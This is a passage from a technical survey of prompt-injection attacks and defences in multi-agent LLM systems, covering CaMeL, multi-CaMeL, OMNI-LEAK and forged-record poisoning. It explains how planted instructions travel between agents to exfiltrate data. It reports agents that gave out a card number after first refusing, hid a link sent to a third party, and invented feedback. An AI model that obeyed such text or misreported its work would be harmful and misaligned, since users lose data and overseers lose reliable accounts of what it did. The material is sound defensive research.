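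Repeated exposure to a request can also weaken an agent's resistance to it. Wu and colleagues describe a run in which an agent built on the Skyvern 1.0 harness had to complete a job application that asked for a credit card number at the end. The agent's prompt warned it throughout the run against giving out sensitive information, and at first it refused to fill in that field. It then failed to notice that it had submitted the form, and started again several times. On later attempts it dismissed the field as irrelevant, then decided that the task required it, and finally entered the number.

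### Text that is harmless to the agent reading it

A guard that checks the page against only the browsing subagent's brief and abilities could let through the planted order to send a copy. The order would seem harmless because that subagent can't send messages, but another agent can. If the guard also had the user's request, it could detect that the user never asked for the copy.

The builder can't rely on the reading agent to catch injections the guard misses. *BrowseSafe++* found that some models recognize an injection when asked to look for one, but follow the same injection while carrying out a task.

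Agents further inside the system also need the user's request. If the planner receives only another agent's summary, it may be unable to distinguish a step the user wanted from one that came from a page. Wu and colleagues tested this in the same study as the job application example, and also measured how much protection filtering the page gave.

### Six harnesses under the same attacks

The study ran six harnesses with seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Qwen family. Of its 505 attack tasks, 158 used planted instructions and 187 used deceptive page designs, such as fake pop-ups or preselected options. In both groups, the attacker wanted the agent to enter private information, download a suspicious file or grant a permission such as camera access. The remaining 160 tasks were harmful requests from the user, which a page filter isn't meant to stop.

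Overall, 32.55% of the attacks succeeded, not counting those where the agent also failed the paired harmless task. The harness made a large difference even with the same model. With GPT-4o, Agent-E resisted 83.79% of attacks, while Skyvern 2.0 resisted only 42.89%.

To find out where a defence took effect, the researchers examined the logs of failed attacks. They marked each stage of each round as unsafe if the attacker's goal was present there and safe if it wasn't. For attacks from web pages, they credited the defence to the stage where the run last changed from unsafe to safe. They then calculated a conditional defence success rate for each stage *j*:

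Conditional_DSR(*j*) = *D*ⱼ / (*T* − *D*₁ − … − *D*ⱼ₋₁)

Here *T* is the number of attacks that count towards the results, and *D*ⱼ is the number stopped at stage *j*. The rate is therefore a share of the attacks that earlier stages did not stop. If perception stops 60 of 100 attacks and planning stops 10 more, planning's rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

The next table gives the success rate for planted instructions, followed by the stage rates for planted instructions and deceptive designs combined:

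| Harness | Planning | Injections that succeeded | Stopped at perception | Stopped at planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | One controller | 49.44% | 10.23% | 35.02% |
| Browser Use, text | One controller | 35.38% | 18.93% | 44.32% |
| Browser Use, screenshots | One controller | 40.55% | 9.96% | 47.22% |
| Agent-E | Several roles | 25.16% | 78.99% | 10.65% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | One controller | 8.04% | 15.38% | 78.17% |
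| Skyvern 2.0 | Several roles | 39.79% | 11.83% | 51.44% |

The last stage, which carries out the chosen action, stopped at most 4.07% of the attacks that reached it. By then, an attack usually looks like an ordinary click or form entry.

Agent-E supports the idea of filtering the page before other agents act on it, since most of its defence took effect before planning. Its model receives only a reduced version of the page and can flag suspicious content. In one case, it warned that there was no good reason for a product survey to ask for a credit card number. When an attack got past this stage, the division into roles could help it succeed. One model would summarize the page's instruction as a step in a plan, such as downloading a required file, and another would carry out that step as a trusted order.

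The stage rates are only approximate. If Agent-E had stopped 78.99% of web attacks at perception, at most 21% could have succeeded, but in the study's overall results, 25.16% of attacks with planted instructions and 23.01% of those with deceptive designs succeeded. Different ways of averaging over the seven models might explain the gap.

Some of the attacks contained no planted instruction for a filter to find. In these, which Wu and colleagues call naive attacks, the page only offered an opportunity for unsafe behaviour, such as a credit card field in a form for choosing courses. In the injection tasks, they succeeded against SeeAct 50.00% of the time, about as often as attacks with explicit instructions (49.37%). A detector that searches for commands would pass such a page, and the agent could still give away the card number.

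### Removing the filter and restoring the user's request

The researchers also changed one feature of a harness at a time and measured the effect. They used GPT-4o and a sample of 100 attacks from web pages:

| Harness | Change | Stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | Filter removed, so the model receives every page element | Perception | 56.94% | 50.70% |
| Agent-E | Planner also receives the user's original request | Planning | 19.35% | 43.59% |
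| Skyvern 1.0 | Instruction to keep to the user's goal removed | Planning | 70.73% | 54.05% |

Removing Agent-E's filter reduced the share of attacks stopped at the perception stage by only 6.24 percentage points, to about half. Most of that stage's protection must therefore have come from something other than the filter, probably the model's own judgement of what it read. The published percentages match 41 of 72 attacks stopped with the filter and 36 of 71 without it, and a difference of five attacks could easily be chance.

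Giving the planner the user's request had a larger effect, raising the share of attacks stopped at that stage by 24.24 points. That increase is consistent with the planner stopping 6 of 31 attacks before the change and 17 of 39 after it. On those counts, 25 attacks would have got past both stages before the change and 22 after it, an improvement of only about three, because more attacks reached the planner in the second run. The result supports giving the planner the request, which adds almost no overhead, but doesn't show that this can replace other defences.

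In the hotel system, the orchestrator has the user's request, but the messaging subagent doesn't. Including the request in the subagent's brief would let it check that the user had asked for one message to one colleague. Wu and colleagues tested this kind of change on a planner, not on an agent that carries out actions, so the benefit for the messaging subagent is an extrapolation.

### Why the planning figures don't compare planner designs

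The planning rates of Agent-E (10.65%) and Skyvern 1.0 (78.17%) aren't directly comparable because the two planners faced different attacks. Agent-E's planner received only the roughly one-fifth of attacks that had got past its perception stage, while Skyvern 1.0's received about 85%. If perception removes the obvious attacks, the planner is left with the difficult ones and will have a lower rate even if it is equally good. Agent-E's lower rate therefore doesn't establish that splitting the planning between several roles makes a system less secure.

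The two versions of Skyvern seem to offer a better comparison. Planted instructions succeeded 8.04% of the time against version 1.0, which has a single controller, and 39.79% of the time against version 2.0, which has several roles. However, version 2.0 also uses a language model instead of fixed rules to turn decisions into browser actions, and its prompts are different. Version 1.0 stopped 42.79% of harmful user requests while interpreting the goal, and version 2.0 stopped 8.13%.

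Other results in the study suggest the opposite. Skyvern 2.0 stopped a larger share of web attacks at planning than three of the four single-controller harnesses. Agent-E, which also divides the planning, had the lowest overall attack success rate of the six harnesses, at 20.24%. According to the conference reviewers' summary printed with the paper, controlled changes support the findings on filtering and on keeping to the user's goal, but the comparison of single and multiple planners is based on observed differences between harnesses.

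## Passing results between agents without passing instructions

An agent that has the user's request can check a strange brief against it, but must still detect that something is wrong. Peters-Gill and colleagues developed a stricter defence, which keeps text from tools and web pages out of every brief. It extends CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence for a single agent.

### CaMeL for one agent

CaMeL applies the dual-LLM pattern by having a model write a program. If one agent did the whole hotel task, CaMeL would work like this:

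1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but no reviews. It writes a Python program that fetches the reviews, has them summarized and sends the result to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the reviews and stores them in a variable. The planning model never sees the variable's content.
3. The program gives the reviews to a quarantined model, which returns a summary.
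4. The interpreter records where each value came from and which other values it depends on. It treats the summary as untrusted because the summary depends on the reviews.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values in the call against security policies. According to TechSpot, it can block the action or ask the user to confirm it.

The planted review can distort the summary but can't add a second message to the program, so the agent has control-flow integrity.

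The policies in the last step deal with the data flow. Suppose the user had asked the agent to write to the address on the hotel's page. An attacker who controlled the quarantined model could make it return a different address, and the program would send the message there even though its steps hadn't changed. A policy could forbid sending private data to a recipient who isn't authorized to read it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call a system CaMeL-secure under a policy if it has control-flow integrity and enforces the policy on every tool call.

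The CaMeL experiments ran with all policies switched off, because the results would otherwise have depended on the choice of policies. The attack figures therefore show how well CaMeL protects the control flow without them.

### How three protected agents leaked applicant data

Peters-Gill and colleagues define a hierarchical agent-as-tool system as a triple (*A*, *H*, *T*):

- *A* is the set of agents, from *A*₀ to *A*ₙ.
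- *H* is a directed tree with *A*₀ at its root. An arrow from *A*ᵢ to *A*ⱼ means that *A*ᵢ can call *A*ⱼ as a tool.
- *T* is the set of all tools. Each agent *A*ᵢ has its own subset *T*ᵢ and can also call its child agents.

In the hotel system, *A*₀ is the orchestrator, and arrows run from it to the browsing subagent *A*₁ and the messaging subagent *A*₂. *T*₀ is empty, *T*₁ contains the tool for opening pages, and *T*₂ contains the tool for sending messages.

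The researchers built a system with the same structure to test whether CaMeL still works when every agent has its own copy. An orchestrator directed an SQL agent, which could query a database, and a notification agent, which could send emails and Slack messages. All three agents used GPT-5.2 as both the planning model and the quarantined model. The user asked the system to summarize all job applicants' information and send the summary to Julie on Slack. A database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

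The three planning models received different text:

| Agent | What its planning model read | Effect of the planted text on its program |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The user's request | None |
| SQL agent | A request for the applicant data | None |
| Notification agent | An order to send Julie the summary, with the summary included | An extra step that emailed the data to the outside address |

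The orchestrator's planning model never read the applicant data. It wrote a program with a placeholder in the last instruction, which the interpreter replaced with the summary when the program ran. The notification agent then received the completed instruction as a request from its user. Its planning model wrote a program that carried out both orders in the instruction, messaging Julie and emailing the outside address.

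Control-flow integrity allows the user's instruction to determine an agent's plan, and the notification agent's user is the orchestrator. Untrusted text had become part of the orchestrator's instruction, so the rule failed to protect the system even though every agent followed it.

A policy might not have helped either. If the notification agent's interpreter treats the whole brief as the user's words, it has no record that the summary came from a database, so it would not apply a rule about database content to it. A fixed list of permitted recipients would still have stopped the email.

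### When protection composes

A security property composes if a system has it whenever all the system's parts have it. The applicant example proves that CaMeL's protection doesn't always compose. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that it composes only under very narrow conditions.

Their argument relies on an assumption about what the agents can do, which they call expressivity. It has two parts, and calling another agent counts as using a tool:

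- For every agent and every tool it has, some request makes the agent use the tool and return the result.
- For every pair of tools an agent has, some request makes the agent use one and then use the other with input that depends on the result. The two tools may be the same.

Most useful agents meet this assumption, because an agent that couldn't use the result of one step in the next would be little help with the hotel task.

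The claim is that a system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it individually. The proof starts with an agent that has such a tool. This agent must have a parent or a child, since the system has at least two agents.

If an agent has a child agent and a tool that returns untrusted data, at least one request will make it use the tool and then write the child a brief that depends on the result. The child's plan then depends on untrusted data.

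If the agent has a parent, some request makes the parent call it, receive the tool's result, and call it again with a brief that depends on that result. The agent's second plan then depends on untrusted data. In the hotel system, the orchestrator might ask the browsing subagent for the name of the nearest station, then ask it to look up trains from that station. Text planted in the name would enter the second brief. This requires only two agents, so removing the messaging subagent alone wouldn't restore the guarantee.

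The proof establishes that a suitable request exists, but not how common such requests are or how often a model obeys the planted text. It also shows where a builder could intervene. If the harness never lets a tool's result influence a later brief, the second part of the assumption is false and the proof no longer applies. For instance, the orchestrator could write all three browsing briefs before any subagent opens a page. The messaging brief is harder to isolate this way because the message has to contain what the browsing subagent found.

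### An attack that separate protection can stop

Protecting each agent separately still prevents attacks that need to change the plan of the agent that reads the planted text. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack. The system in the paper also has an orchestrator, an SQL agent and a notification agent. Its database contains a public table and a private one with employees' social security numbers. The SQL agent can open the private table only for users with the right privileges.

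The attacker doesn't have permission to read the social security numbers, so they plant an instruction in a department name in the public table. When a privileged user asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in, the SQL agent reads the department name, follows the instruction and fetches the social security numbers. Its report includes an instruction for the orchestrator to forward them, and the notification agent emails them to the attacker. The access control works correctly throughout, but it allows the query because the user asking the question is privileged.

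Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials for each of five models and counted an attack as successful only if the right numbers reached the right address. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the data about once in four to nine queries, depending on the size of the database and whether the attacker knew its structure. GPT-4.1 leaked it once in 17 to 56 queries, and Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 9 to 20. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked it in only one configuration, about once in 500 queries, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. The researchers point out that even one leak in 500 queries could expose a company of 100 people within five days.

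They also compared an SQL agent working alone with the same agent behind an orchestrator. Neither set-up had a notification agent, so the attack asked for the private data to be copied into the public table. The figures below are the average number of queries per successful attack, so a lower number means a more vulnerable system. The ranges cover three database sizes:

| Model | SQL agent alone | SQL agent with an orchestrator |
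|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12–42 | 8–13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 167–250 | 42–63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23–39 | 24–62 |
| o4-mini | 250 on two sizes, no success on the third | 225–500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | 78–500 |

Adding the orchestrator made GPT-4.1 roughly three to five times as vulnerable, but made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly less so. Some of the other differences are unreliable, because a figure of 250 or more represents only one or two successful attacks. Still, a test of one agent doesn't predict how the larger system will behave. The experiment used a database and no defence, so it can't show whether the same is true of page filters.

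With CaMeL, the SQL agent's planning model would write its query before the agent read any department name, so the planted text couldn't add a query to the private table. Peters-Gill and colleagues rebuilt the system with CaMeL on each agent and GPT-5.2 as the model, and the attack failed in all five trials. Five trials are too few to measure an attack that often succeeds less than once in 20 queries, so writing the query before reading the data is better evidence of protection than the trial results.

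The applicant attack got past the same protection because the user had already asked for the data, so the attacker only needed the last agent to send it to one more address.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

Multi-CaMeL, the defence that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, changes the way one agent calls another. Each call has a message, which the child's planning model reads, and a set of variables, which it doesn't. The child's program can fetch a variable by name when it runs. In the hotel system, the messaging subagent's planning model would receive something like this:

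| | Each agent has its own CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Message | "Send this recommendation to the colleague", followed by the recommendation | "Send the provided content to the recipient" |
| Variables | None | "content" and "recipient", with their values hidden |
| Where planted text can end up | In the subagent's instructions | In the text that the colleague receives |

The parent agent's prompt tells it to put anything it learned from a tool into the variables. A model could ignore that, so the interpreter enforces two rules:

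- The message must not depend on the output of any tool. A child agent's report counts as tool output.
- A variable keeps the record of its origin when it moves to another agent. A policy about database content can therefore still apply two agents later.

The message rule is enough to restore control-flow integrity for the whole system. The root agent's program depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, so the messages in it do too. The same is then true of each child's program, down to the bottom of the tree. Replacing each call with the program of the agent it calls produces a single plan that no tool output has influenced.

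Untrusted data can still influence which of the plan's existing branches runs, which is called branch steering. For example, the orchestrator's program might contain a separate call to recommend each hotel, and a planted review could change which call runs.

In one pair of their recorded runs, the user asks the system to visit the websites of two people, Dora and Eve, and send each of them feedback. The pages contain a planted instruction to send a link to someone called Alice. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and CaMeL on each agent, the web agent returned the pages in full, and the orchestrator's program pasted them into its briefs for the Slack agent. The Slack agent messaged Alice twice, once for each brief. It mentioned the link in its reports, but the orchestrator did not mention it in its final answer to the user.

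With multi-CaMeL, the Slack agent did not follow a different instruction planted on the same pages. The researchers describe the user's task as completed, but the feedback was invented. The orchestrator wrote praise for Dora's "clean design" and Eve's "engaging" posts into its program before the system had opened either page. A planning model that can't read pages has to query the quarantined model about them, and here it didn't. In the hotel system, a similar program could send the colleague a list of plausible reasons that no guest gave.

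In the same run, the program had the quarantined model extract Dora's email address from her page and then invited that address to the Slack workspace. If planted text had changed the address, the program would have invited a stranger while still following its plan. Multi-CaMeL preserves the information a policy would need to prevent such an invitation, but somebody has to write the policy.

### Results on MultiAgentDojo

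To measure the effect of each version, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, whose tasks cover office work, banking, Slack and travel, into a multi-agent benchmark called MultiAgentDojo. They divided each area's tools among two to four subagents and added an orchestrator. They then combined every user task with every attack in its area, which gave 949 attacked tasks for each model and configuration. Another 97 tasks contained no attack. The five models completed an average of about 68% of these both before and after the change, so dividing the tools didn't make the benchmark noticeably harder.

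No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. The other results were as follows, with "separate CaMeL" meaning that each agent has its own:

| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, separate CaMeL | Harmless tasks, no CaMeL | Harmless tasks, separate CaMeL | Harmless tasks, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
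| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The mean attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with separate CaMeL and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Of the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version.

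Security greatly reduced the number of tasks the older models completed. GPT-4.1 completed over two-thirds fewer tasks under multi-CaMeL, and GPT-5.5 completed about a quarter fewer. Most of the drop came from CaMeL itself, because an agent that plans in advance can't add a step when a result shows it needs one. The planning model also has to write code for results it hasn't seen, so the researchers added a description of the output format to every tool.

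They measured usefulness again on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator and four subagents answer questions about industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 completed 87.5% of 112 tasks without CaMeL, 82.1% with separate CaMeL and 79.5% with multi-CaMeL. Across all five models, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points with separate CaMeL and by another 3.2 with multi-CaMeL.

Some of these failures came from subagents that couldn't find the requested data and returned something similar, such as figures for a different period. The parent's program didn't check for this and used the substituted data. The same could happen if the browsing subagent found no price for three nights and returned the price for two.

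### Nine attacks and a proof

The difference between 0.2% and 0.0% is only nine successful attacks out of 4,745, five with GPT-4.1 and four with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of these models, the confidence intervals for separate CaMeL and multi-CaMeL overlap. The experiment alone would hardly justify using multi-CaMeL, which lowered GPT-5.5's task completion rate by another seven percentage points.

All nine attacks were cases of boundary laundering, though, and the proof shows why such attacks remain possible even though they rarely succeeded here. The benchmark may also underestimate how often they succeed. Its attacks are fixed texts written for single agents, whereas an attacker who knew about the boundary could word an instruction so that a summary would preserve it. With separate CaMeL, GPT-4.1 also failed most of the harmless tasks, so in many attacked runs the planted text may never have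 reached the next agent.

GPT-5.5 had an attack success rate of zero even without any defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as general resistance. They cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model.

The tasks also differ from real browsing. MultiAgentDojo's web agent can only fetch a page's text or post a page. It doesn't look at a rendered page or decide where to click. Foerster and colleagues' computer-use agent, which also planned in advance, failed most of its tasks when it had only one plan, so multi-CaMeL could reduce task completion much more on live websites than it did in these tests.

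The proof of this guarantee assumes that the interpreter catches every dependency, but CaMeL's interpreter can miss one when a program uses data to choose a value rather than copying the data. For example, if a program sets a variable to one value when a review mentions noise and to another when it doesn't, the variable may keep its trusted label even though the review determined its value. Multi-CaMeL uses the same interpreter, so such a variable could enter a message.

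The method is also limited to trees of agents in which each call starts fresh. An agent that remembers an earlier conversation may read old tool output as part of its instructions, and agents that share a memory or message each other directly have no single boundary to protect. *SPA* (2026) addresses a related problem for a single agent that handles a series of requests. It stores results with labels for confidentiality and trustworthiness, and later plans can use a result without the planning model reading it. A multi-agent system with shared memory would need something similar, so that a note saved from a hotel page would still be treated as data a month later.

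### Signing and sanitizing messages

Multi-CaMeL requires a builder to redesign every agent, so simpler measures are tempting. One is to have each agent sign its messages cryptographically. In the six-agent financial system that Paul and Nandy tested, each signed message also included a record of the agents that had contributed to it, and the recipients set unsigned messages aside. The researchers compared signing with three other measures:

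| Defence | Attacks in user input | Attacks in tool outputs | Attacks in messages between agents | Attacks on the orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitizers at every agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools restricted by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring for unusual messages | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
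| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Signing and sanitizing appear to complement each other perfectly, but the test design is a reason for caution about these percentages. The researchers tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 texts each, on three models and reported the highest rate among the models. The starting figures may therefore combine the worst results of different models rather than describe any one system.

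Some of the numbers also don't fit this design. Four kinds of attack with 50 attempts each could give a rate of 2.5% or 3.0%, but not 2.8%, so the tests of the defences must have used a different number of attempts or a different calculation. The paper's overall result is a fall from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the four categories by their number of attacks gives the same starting rate, but 3.2% for the combined defences.

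A more basic objection to relying on signatures is that a signature only proves the orchestrator wrote a brief, and the orchestrator also writes the brief that contains the reviewer's instruction. The messaging subagent would find the signature valid and send the copy. Signing helps if an attacker can insert forged messages into the system, which someone who writes a hotel review usually can't do.

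### Tokens, permission and an observer

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) compares proving who approved an action with checking whether the action is allowed. In the system tested, a researcher agent retrieves documents, a validator agent approves or rejects an action, and an executor carries it out on a database of emails. A supervisor without a language model passes the task along. The researcher and validator run on Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

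The executor checked that the validator's approval came with a signed token, valid for one use on one task. It then had a separate program, the policy oracle, compare the action and the data it would touch with a list of permissions. The oracle never read retrieved text.

In one attack, the researchers replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything and had the key for signing tokens. With neither the token check nor the oracle, all the unsafe actions went ahead. The token check alone stopped none of them, because the attacker could sign a valid token. The oracle alone stopped all of them, as did both checks together. This comparison used 60 tasks, with one run of each.

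The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the oracle's list initially came from the same labels the researchers used to score the results. They got zero again with a list written without the labels, but the same group wrote both that list and the tasks.

In the other attack, which is closer to the hotel review, the researcher agent retrieved a document with a planted claim that the action already had approval. The claim caused no unsafe actions, even without the checks, because the validator flagged it as suspicious. But with the checks in place, the claim also led the validator to block 49.1% of the safe tasks. Planted text can therefore stop legitimate work even if no agent obeys it.

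Safin and colleagues then added an observer, a separate call to the same model that deleted claims of prior approval before the validator read the researcher's summary. The share of safe tasks blocked fell to 7.4%. The validator approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, up from none, and the executor's checks stopped them all. Deleting the obvious sign of an attack made the validator more useful but slightly easier to mislead, which was acceptable only because the executor's checks came afterward. The planted claim was very conspicuous, so the observer might do worse against a subtler one.

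A policy oracle is simple and valuable for the hotel system. The harness could derive a rule from the user's request, allowing the messaging subagent to send only one message, to the named colleague. This would stop the unwanted copy no matter how the planted text reached the subagent, but it would not prevent or correct a wrong ranking. The rule must come from the request, not the orchestrator's brief, which may already contain the outside address.

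### One checkpoint for all agents

An oracle that checks each action separately can miss a harmful sequence of ordinary actions. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an accounting agent that reads payroll data, a finance agent that uses it in a report, and a sales agent that sends the report to a customer. Each agent does its normal job, but together they leak the payroll data.

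OpenAgentFlow puts one checkpoint in front of every action by every agent. It converts clicks, tool calls and other actions into a common format that includes the agent, target, content and known origin of the data. It also keeps its own record of sensitive values, so it doesn't depend on the agents' reports. If one agent looks up a phone number and another later puts it into an email, the checkpoint can recognize the number.

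The system first applies simple rules and comparisons with recorded values, then uses language models to judge the remaining cases. On the developers' own set of 300 cases, it blocked 95.35% of attacks and wrongly blocked 7.81% of harmless actions. On 1,220 recorded steps from AgentDojo, it caught 96.59% of the unsafe actions and interrupted 1.96% of the safe ones. When the language model that made the system's final judgements judged every step directly, it caught 98.58% of the unsafe actions but interrupted 11.41% of the safe ones.

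It did worse on live Android apps, where it blocked 82.50% of attacks, which matches 33 out of 40. In the 300-case set, many of the errors involved disguised sensitive values that the comparison missed. Multi-CaMeL avoids this weakness because it tracks a value through the program even if the value is reworded.

The checkpoint also covers only actions that pass through it. If the browsing subagent typed a request to a hotel site's booking assistant, the checkpoint would register only text being entered into a page, because the booking itself would happen on the hotel's side.

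### If only typed answers cross the boundary

With Untrusted Content Masking, a browsing agent receives only typed answers about hidden text, such as a number or a choice from a list. None of these studies tested masking in a system with several agents, so what follows is inference.

If the browsing subagent could report only such typed answers to the orchestrator, and ordinary code checked every one, the orchestrator would receive three average scores. The scores might be false, but they couldn't contain an outside address or an order to send a copy, so the orchestrator would have no planted sentence to put into the messaging brief.

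The brief would still depend on untrusted data, because a false score could change the recommended hotel. But with only three hotels, the orchestrator could write a brief recommending each one before the browsing subagent opens a page. The scores would then select one of the three briefs. This is branch steering, which control-flow integrity permits. Typed answers could therefore give this boundary the protection that multi-CaMeL provides in general, without an interpreter that tracks every value.

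The system should check what passes between the agents as well as what passes from the page to the browsing subagent. The browsing subagent may still read and obey a planted instruction if someone labels the page incorrectly or if the site's owner planted it. A check on the subagent's report would then keep the instruction from reaching the messaging subagent. The browsing subagent could still report false scores and misuse its own tools, for example by putting data into a web address it opens.

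The protection weakens as the permitted answers can carry more information. A choice from ten options carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A 20-character address drawn from 40 possible characters needs about 106 bits, so 33 such answers could encode one. That is dangerous only if something on the receiving side assembles the answers into text, which the orchestrator would have no reason to do unless its program or prompt included that step.

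The colleague also wants reasons, which scores alone don't provide. The orchestrator could have the browsing subagent check a fixed list of topics, such as noise and cleanliness, and build sentences from the answers. If the message has to quote the guests, a data channel like multi-CaMeL's would need to carry the quotations to the outgoing message without the messaging subagent's planning model reading them. The colleague would then receive whatever the reviewer wrote. If an AI assistant reads the colleague's incoming messages, the planted instruction would reach it too.

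## Subagents that run on weaker models

The browsing subagent in the hotel system may read hundreds of reviews, while the orchestrator reads only a few reports. A builder could save money by running the subagent on a cheaper, weaker model and keeping a stronger one for the orchestrator. Anthropic lists cost control among the uses of subagents and gives its small Haiku model as an example. With this setup, the orchestrator has to make decisions based on reviews that only the weaker subagent has read.

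### A forged record among genuine files

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested this arrangement on a store of files. They wrote 180 short fictional passages with a question about each, such as which of two people designed the Velra compact. For each question, they kept the one genuine file that gives the answer and added forged material that supports the wrong answer. They counted a run as harmful if the agent answered correctly from the clean store but gave the forged answer from the poisoned one.

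They used six kinds of forgery:

- **Correction:** a notice of an amendment to the earlier record.
- **Gloss:** a note, signed by a supposed senior archivist, that people have misread the record.
- **Volume:** several sources that repeat the false answer.
- **Stacked:** a combination of these three, spread over five documents in a store of 35 files.
- **Clean correction:** the correction notice without its warning signs.
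- **Injection:** an explicit instruction to the reader.

The forged record has the same warning signs in each case. It is dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrects, and it lacks a catalogue line that every genuine record has.

The researchers ran two commercial coding assistants without modifying them. In Anthropic's Claude Code, Opus 5 directed the weaker Haiku 4.5. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol directed the weaker GPT-5.6-Terra. The table gives the number of harmful answers out of 180, with a dash where they ran no test:

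| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Weak model alone | Strong model directing weak one | Strong model directing its equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, gloss | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Codex, gloss | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, stacked | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, stacked | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Claude Code, correction | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, correction | 172 | – | 180 | – |
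| Codex, volume | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| Claude Code, clean correction | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Codex, clean correction | 180 | – | 180 | – |

Wang and Mannby also built a small harness. Three strong models reading alone never failed on the volume forgery in 540 runs. The system failed in 11 of 540 runs when each strong model directed a copy of itself, and in 553 of 900 runs when they directed weaker models. Some of the weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo, are so old that few builders would choose them today, but the system also failed in 92 of 180 runs with the newer GPT-5-nano.

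Codex was vulnerable to the gloss, but the volume forgery had no effect on it. A builder who tests a system with one kind of false record therefore learns little about how it will handle another kind.

### What the controls rule out

Delegation itself might cause errors, for example if details get lost between the agents. To check this, the researchers repeated the delegated runs on a store without forgeries. Neither product gave a wrong answer in 180 runs, so the subagents could evidently find and report the right fact when nothing contradicted it.

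The runs in which a strong model directed an equally strong one point to the same conclusion. These systems also passed a report from one agent to another, but they almost never adopted the forged answer. The difference between the models doing the reading seems to matter more than the number of agents.

A third control, the matched brief, addresses the possibility that a weak model might do worse because it received a vaguer question. In the direct test, a strong model working alone had to choose between two named people, whereas an orchestrator wrote its own brief and typically asked the subagent to summarize the files. The researchers therefore gave the subagent the exact question from the direct test. They could do this only in their own harness, and they report no separate figures for the result. The wording could still explain part of the effect in the two products, although the strong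 subagents seem to have managed with similar briefs.

How a report arrives also matters. In another test, models adopted a forged report in 102 of 120 runs when it came as a subagent's result, but in only 18 of 39 when the identical text came as a message from a fellow agent. Models seem to give more weight to output from a subagent they called than to a message from a peer.

### Warning signs that never reach the orchestrator

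In Claude Code, the researchers could read the reports that Haiku sent to Opus. With the stacked forgery, Opus pointed out the missing catalogue information in all 180 runs when it read the files itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180 runs.

When the report included the warning, the orchestrator still gave the forged answer in 21 of 96 runs. When the report left it out, the count works out to 54 of 84, so losing the warning appears to matter a great deal. With the gloss, the link is much weaker. The system failed in 4 of the 55 runs whose reports kept the warning and in 16 of the 125 whose reports didn't, a difference that could be chance.

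Wang and Mannby suggest that a model that delegates also loses the occasion to check claims. Opus made an average of 6.3 rounds of tool calls when it read the stacked store itself and 3.2 when it delegated. The attack failed in a code repository, where a single text search could verify a claim, but worked in an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive, with 32 harmful answers in 60 delegated runs and none in 59 direct ones. Wang and Mannby call their explanation a hypothesis because they never forced or forbade a check while keeping delegation the same.

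Something similar can happen on the web without any visible subagent. When Claude Code fetches a page, a separate model call usually reads it and returns only an answer to Claude's question. Anthropic calls the fetch tool "lossy by design" and warns that a detail may be missing only because Claude's question didn't cover it. If Claude asks which hotel guests prefer, the answer may not mention that the most enthusiastic review came from an account with no other reviews.

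### Is a system only as safe as its weakest agent?

Wang and Mannby's results support a narrower claim than the one they make. With the stacked forgery, Haiku alone failed on 136 of 180 facts, while Opus directing Haiku failed on 75, so the strong orchestrator removed almost half of the errors. Haiku alone had handled 18 of those 75 facts correctly, and the two sets of errors overlapped no more than chance would produce, so the system wasn't simply repeating Haiku's mistakes. Some of the mismatch is noise, since repeated runs on the same fact disagreed 13% of the time.

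The strong models were also less reliable than the paper's summary suggests. The summary's figure of two harmful answers in 1,080 direct trials covers only four selected combinations of harness and forgery. Including the other direct tests in the same table brings the total to 686 harmful answers in 2,340 trials, or 29%. More than half of these came from the clean correction, which even a careful reader has little reason to doubt. Without it, the rate is still 17%, mostly because Codex, working alone, failed on 172 of 180 ordinary corrections and 99 of 180 stacked ones, and a weak reader can do little additional damage where the strong model already fails.

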